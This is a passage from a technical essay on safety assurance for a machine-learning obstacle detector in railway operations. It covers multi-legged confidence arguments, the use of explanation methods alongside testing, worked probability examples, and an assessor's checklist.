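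An older structure gives explanations a clearer place. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) divides the argument into two branches, one showing that the failure probability meets its target and the other that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In this structure, analysis during development helps the developers meet the target but does not count as evidence that they have met it. A heat map that led engineers to find and remove a shortcut would therefore belong in the second branch, and the new test results in the first.

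### Two-legged arguments

Safety engineers have long supported important claims with two separate lines of argument. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station did so for the software of its main protection system. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, call each line a leg, made up of evidence and assumptions that together support a claim with a certain confidence.

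Suppose one leg of the argument gives 90% confidence in a claim if the leg's assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, so the leg gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confidence overall. The benefit of adding an equally strong second leg depends on how likely it is that both legs' assumptions are false.

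| Chance that both legs rest on false assumptions | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the value for independent assumptions) | 89.1% |

In this calculation, two sound legs give no more confidence than one, so confidence cannot exceed 90%. The second leg still removes nearly all the doubt about assumptions if the two legs rarely fail together, but it removes none if they always do.

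*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a two-legged safety argument for a protection system. One leg is testing, and the other is verification, a mathematical check that the software matches its specification. Both the test oracle and the specification can be wrong. In one example, each leg alone leaves about 12% doubt that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, and the two together leave 4.5%.

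That example is a favourable one. The oracle and the specification are both wrong with a probability of 10%, whereas independence would give 17.5%. Applying the same formula to other values shows how much this matters:

| Chance that oracle and specification are both wrong | Doubt with testing alone | Doubt with both legs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Littlewood and Wright's example) | 12% | 4.5% |
| 17.5% (independent) | 13% | 6.9% |
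| 25% | 13% | 9.1% |

The individual chances of a wrong oracle and a wrong specification are the same in every row.

A second leg can even reduce confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 10,006 tests without a failure give 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful verification lowers it to 96.7%. They assume that verification against a wrong specification always succeeds, so a success is partly evidence that the specification is wrong. They concede that some of the example's numbers look unrealistic. The mechanism is still relevant to explanations, because some methods produce reassuring heat maps for almost any model.

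Assessors can also be too pessimistic about a second leg. Bloomfield and Rushby combine a leg that gives 95% confidence with one that gives 90%. If the legs are independent, multiplying their doubts (5% × 10% = 0.5%) gives 99.5% confidence. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the legs are independent and sufficient, multiplying by that 90% gives 89.5%, which is less than the first leg gives alone.

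That is less than the 95% from the first leg alone. If the assessor doubts only that the legs are independent, they can still rely on the stronger leg when the legs are not, and the result is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. An assessor who cannot defend any figure for independence should claim 95%, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for legs that may overlap completely.

### Explanations as support for the testing leg

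A verification leg can support the failure target by itself, because software without faults meets any target. A detector may use the right features and still miss too many people, so an explanation cannot support the target by itself and is more useful for supporting an assumption of the testing leg.

Suppose the depot tests give 99% confidence if no hidden shortcut makes them misleading, and the assessor estimates a 10% chance that one does. The overall confidence is then 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1%. Running more tests of the same kind cannot raise it above 90%.

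Now suppose the engineers use an explanation method that finds 81% of such shortcuts and raises false alarms on 4.4% of sound detectors. Hasić and colleagues measured these rates for single outputs, and they are applied here to whole detectors for illustration. A clean result lowers the chance of a hidden shortcut from 10% to 2.2% and raises the confidence to 96.9%. If the method finds only 10% of shortcuts, the confidence rises only to 89.6%. Whether the explanation is worth more than further tests therefore depends on the method's detection rate, which engineers can measure.

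### A worked example with shared data

The following calculation is illustrative, and all its starting figures are invented. An assessor gives the claim about the depot detector a 50% chance of being true before seeing any evidence. A detector that satisfies the claim passes the test with probability 0.95. One that does not satisfy it passes with probability 0.2, which allows for the possibility that the test scenes were too easy. After a pass, the chance that the claim is true is:

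0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

The engineers then obtain a clean explanation, meaning one that shows no shortcut. A detector that satisfies the claim produces one with probability 0.9, and a detector that does not, with probability 0.4. If the explanation is independent of the test, the chance rises to:

0.83 × 0.9 / (0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.4) = 0.91

But the test scenes and the images for the heat maps may come from the same flawed data set. If everyone in that data set wears a vest, a detector that relies on vests passes the test. Its heat maps may also look harmless, because the vest lies within the person's outline. The heat maps are then least likely to reveal flaws in the detectors that pass the test without satisfying the claim. The 0.4 has to apply to these detectors, but the correct value for them may be much higher.

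| Chance of a clean explanation when the claim is false but the test was passed | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.82 |

At 0.85, the explanation adds almost no evidence. At 0.95, a clean explanation is slight evidence that the detector is flawed, because flawed detectors produce clean explanations more often than sound detectors do.

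Engineers who plant shortcuts to measure an explanation method should include flawed models that pass the ordinary tests, because a high detection rate on models that the tests would have rejected anyway is weak evidence of what the explanation adds. Engineers can also make the two legs of the argument less dependent by collecting the images for the explanations elsewhere, with other clothing and backgrounds, and by having different people judge them.

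### The case for relying on validation

Doctors prescribe paracetamol although theories differ on how it relieves pain. Randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue that medical AI should likewise be validated thoroughly in many different populations, and that regulators should not require explanations of single outputs. *The AI/ML Wars* (Mayo, 2022) quotes them alongside Babic and colleagues, who want regulators to look at how a system performs when its intended users operate it.

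A strong argument for this position is that a trial measures the outcome that the safety claim is about, and statisticians can calculate its error rates. Explanation methods usually come without error rates. Mayo quotes this objection from David Watson, who nevertheless supports explainable AI.

Detectors differ from medicines in two ways. A tablet made next year contains the same molecule as the one in the trial, but a retrained detector is a new product. The targets can also be very different. A trial with a few thousand patients can support a useful claim about how often a painkiller causes a particular harm, but no feasible test is long enough to support a claim that a detector meets the freight train's limit.

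Mayo suggests using explanation to probe a model severely, which means looking for flaws in a way that would probably find any that exist. Planting shortcuts in a model makes this possible because testers can then measure the error rates that Watson found missing.

### The case for more than black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al.) argues that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and some failures occur only on rare inputs that ordinary test sets leave out. An auditor with the network's gradients can calculate which small changes to an image are most likely to cause a miss, which is more efficient than searching without them. A developer who knows the black-box tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

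They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For the depot detector, this might be more useful than access to the weights, because an auditor who looks through the training pictures can see without a heat map that everyone in them wears a vest.

One reply is that access is only an opportunity to gather evidence. An auditor with all the weights can still find nothing, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting them are imperfect. No finite number of queries can guarantee a model's behaviour without further assumptions, but a claim about failure probability rests on an explicit assumption that the sample is representative. If it is, 2,995 encounters without a miss support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on that probability, whether or not anyone has seen the weights.

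Access matters most for checking that assumption and for finding rare failures. Suppliers may refuse it because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises. A railway has the best chance of getting such access if it asks before signing the purchase contract.

### The case for simpler guards

In their 2024 report on dependability, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the AI component as little as possible and to guard it with conventional software, which engineers can understand almost completely.

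The paper's argument depends on how much prior understanding of a system strengthens the evidence from testing. If engineers know nothing about a system and it runs for n hours without failing, the chance that it survives another n hours is only about even. If conventional assurance has already made them 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same n hours of testing make another 10n hours without failure likely. A neural network doesn't offer such prior confidence, so nearly all the confidence in it has to come from testing. A feasible number of tests can show that the guard, which is simpler, meets a strict target.

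Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the difficulty that a guard for an obstacle detector also has to perceive obstacles. They discuss simple emergency braking as a guard for cars, citing American Automobile Association tests in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A simple guard may also brake hard and often. They suggest using several guards, each designed for a narrow set of conditions, and a separate AI safety layer that reduces how often the guards have to act.

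The AI component then needs to meet a weaker claim, such as "The guard has to intervene no more than once a month". Tests can easily support that claim, and explanations can help engineers find out why the guard intervenes. Sometimes it is easier to change the operation to make a guard possible. For example, a depot could lower the speed limit until a conventional short-range sensor can trigger a stop in time.

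### Whether explanation is necessary

These positions are easier to reconcile once we know the target. For the depot's limit of 1 in 1,000, representative black-box tests can establish the failure rate, and explanation is not strictly necessary. But when the training and test scenes come from the same source, the tests are likely to share the detector's blind spots, so I would still ask for explanation or access to the training data.

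Neither testing nor explaining a single network can give enough confidence that it meets the freight train's limit. If engineers can build a guard that detects obstacles well enough, they should rest most of the safety argument on it. Otherwise, they should narrow the ODD or keep a driver, because more heat maps won't provide the missing confidence.

### When the tests pass but the explanation shows a shortcut

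In the worked example, suppose the explanation shows a shortcut after the detector has passed its tests. A sound detector does this with probability 0.1 and an unsound one with probability 0.6, so the chance that the claim is true falls from 0.83 to 0.44. The engineers should not average the two results or take a vote. They should suspend sub-claim 3 and take these steps:

1. Check that the explanation is faithful to this version of the detector.
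2. Run a paired test of the suspected cue.
3. If the misses increase, correct the detector or restrict its use, and then measure the failure rate on fresh data.
4. If they do not increase, work out how large an effect the test could have overlooked. If that effect would be harmless, record a false alarm and keep the test results.
5. If nobody can run the paired test, assume that the shortcut is real.

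A real shortcut does not always invalidate the measured failure rate. If people without vests were as common in the test scenes as they are in operation, the overall rate already includes the extra misses, although the failure rate for that group may still exceed its own limit.

### When the tests fail but the explanation looks sound

When a test fails but the explanation is clean, the failure takes precedence. With the same invented figures, a failed test lowers the chance that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.06, and a clean explanation raises it only to 0.12. The engineers should first check the oracle for labelling errors. They should check the passed tests just as carefully, or they will remove only the errors that count against the claim. If the misses are real, the explanation can help the engineers look for a cause, but it is not a reason to discount the misses.

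Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a similar conflict between testing and proof. One test failure refutes a proof that the software has no faults of that type. The testing leg may still hold, because 6,635 successful tests with one failure support a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, as do 4,603 successes with no failure. Likewise, one missed person refutes the claim "The detector always recognises a human outline", but a target of 1 in 1,000 may still hold if the test plan allowed for one miss.

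A long run of tests without a failure can also reduce confidence in a claim, because the oracle may be faulty. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 such tests lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the chance that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. The starting figures are again unusual, but testers can guard against this with little effort by mixing in some recordings of known misses and checking that the oracle marks them as failures.

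### What to repeat after a change

A safety case covers one version of the component in one setting. When either changes, engineers have to work out which evidence still applies.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Explanations to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights after retraining | The representative test on fresh data, all paired tests and all earlier failures | All of them |
| New decision threshold, same weights | The representative test and the paired tests | Those that explain the final label; explanations of the score still apply |
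| Errors found in the training data | None if the model stays the same, plus new tests for any fault the errors may have caused | Those that bear on the suspected fault |
| Errors found in the test data or labels | Every result that used them, after correction | Those that used the same images or labels |
| New processor or compressed model | A comparison of outputs and response times; the full test if outputs differ enough to matter | Those that use the network's internals, even if the outputs match |
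| New camera or lens | The representative test and the paired tests, with new images | All of them, with new images |
| Wider ODD | A representative test in the added conditions | A sample from the added conditions, with a search for new shortcuts |
| Narrower ODD | None if enough old tests lie inside the new limits, after reweighting | None if enough of the old sample lies inside |

Engineers also have to recalculate the target if the hazard becomes more frequent or more severe.

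Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that, even without a deliberate change, the operating environment can drift until it includes conditions the designers never considered. Kläs and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a stop-sign detector that may fail unsafely on at most 0.2% of stop signs. To support that limit at 99.99% confidence, the detector has to miss fewer than 149 signs on 100,000 test images.

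Kläs and colleagues count every sign outside the intended conditions as a failure, for instance when the car has crossed a border. If such signs make up 0.05% of those in operation, the limit for the remaining signs falls to about 0.15%, which allows only about 105 misses in the same test. An unchanged detector that missed 130 signs would have passed before but would now fail. Once the out-of-scope share reaches 0.2%, no test result is good enough. The operator should therefore measure this share in service and set a value at which the safety case expires.

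A supplier may also update the model without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out. The operator should have the right to refuse an update and should keep comparing outputs on a fixed set of images after the test campaign ends.

### A checklist for the assessor

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge an assurance case by its logic, its probabilities, its resistance to challenge and the risks that remain. The questions below follow roughly that order.

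| Question | Send the argument back if |
|---|---|
| Does the top claim contain a number, a unit and an ODD? | No test result could refute it |
| Does each piece of evidence support a named sub-claim? | Heat maps appear as general reassurance |
| Does the failure rate come from a representative, independent sample? | It comes from a search for hard cases, or from many frames of a few scenes |
| Did the developers fix the number of tests and permitted failures in advance? | They continued testing until the result was good enough |
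| Who checked the oracle, and how? | Nobody has tried it on known failures |
| Is each explanation faithful to the version in service? | The engineers checked another version, or judged the maps by eye |
| How many planted shortcuts did the same method and readers find? | Nobody knows, or the flawed models would also have failed the ordinary tests |
| Which data, labels and people do the tests and explanations share? | The argument multiplies their doubts although they share a data set |
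| Did a paired test follow every suspected shortcut? | The engineers dismissed a warning because the overall score was good |
| Which counter-claims did the engineers consider, and who proposed them? | All of them came from the development team, or none is still open |
| If people or guards have to catch errors, how often do they succeed? | The argument assumes a catch rate that nobody measured for this task |
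| What would make the safety case expire? | It has no limits for drift, updates or changes in the ODD |
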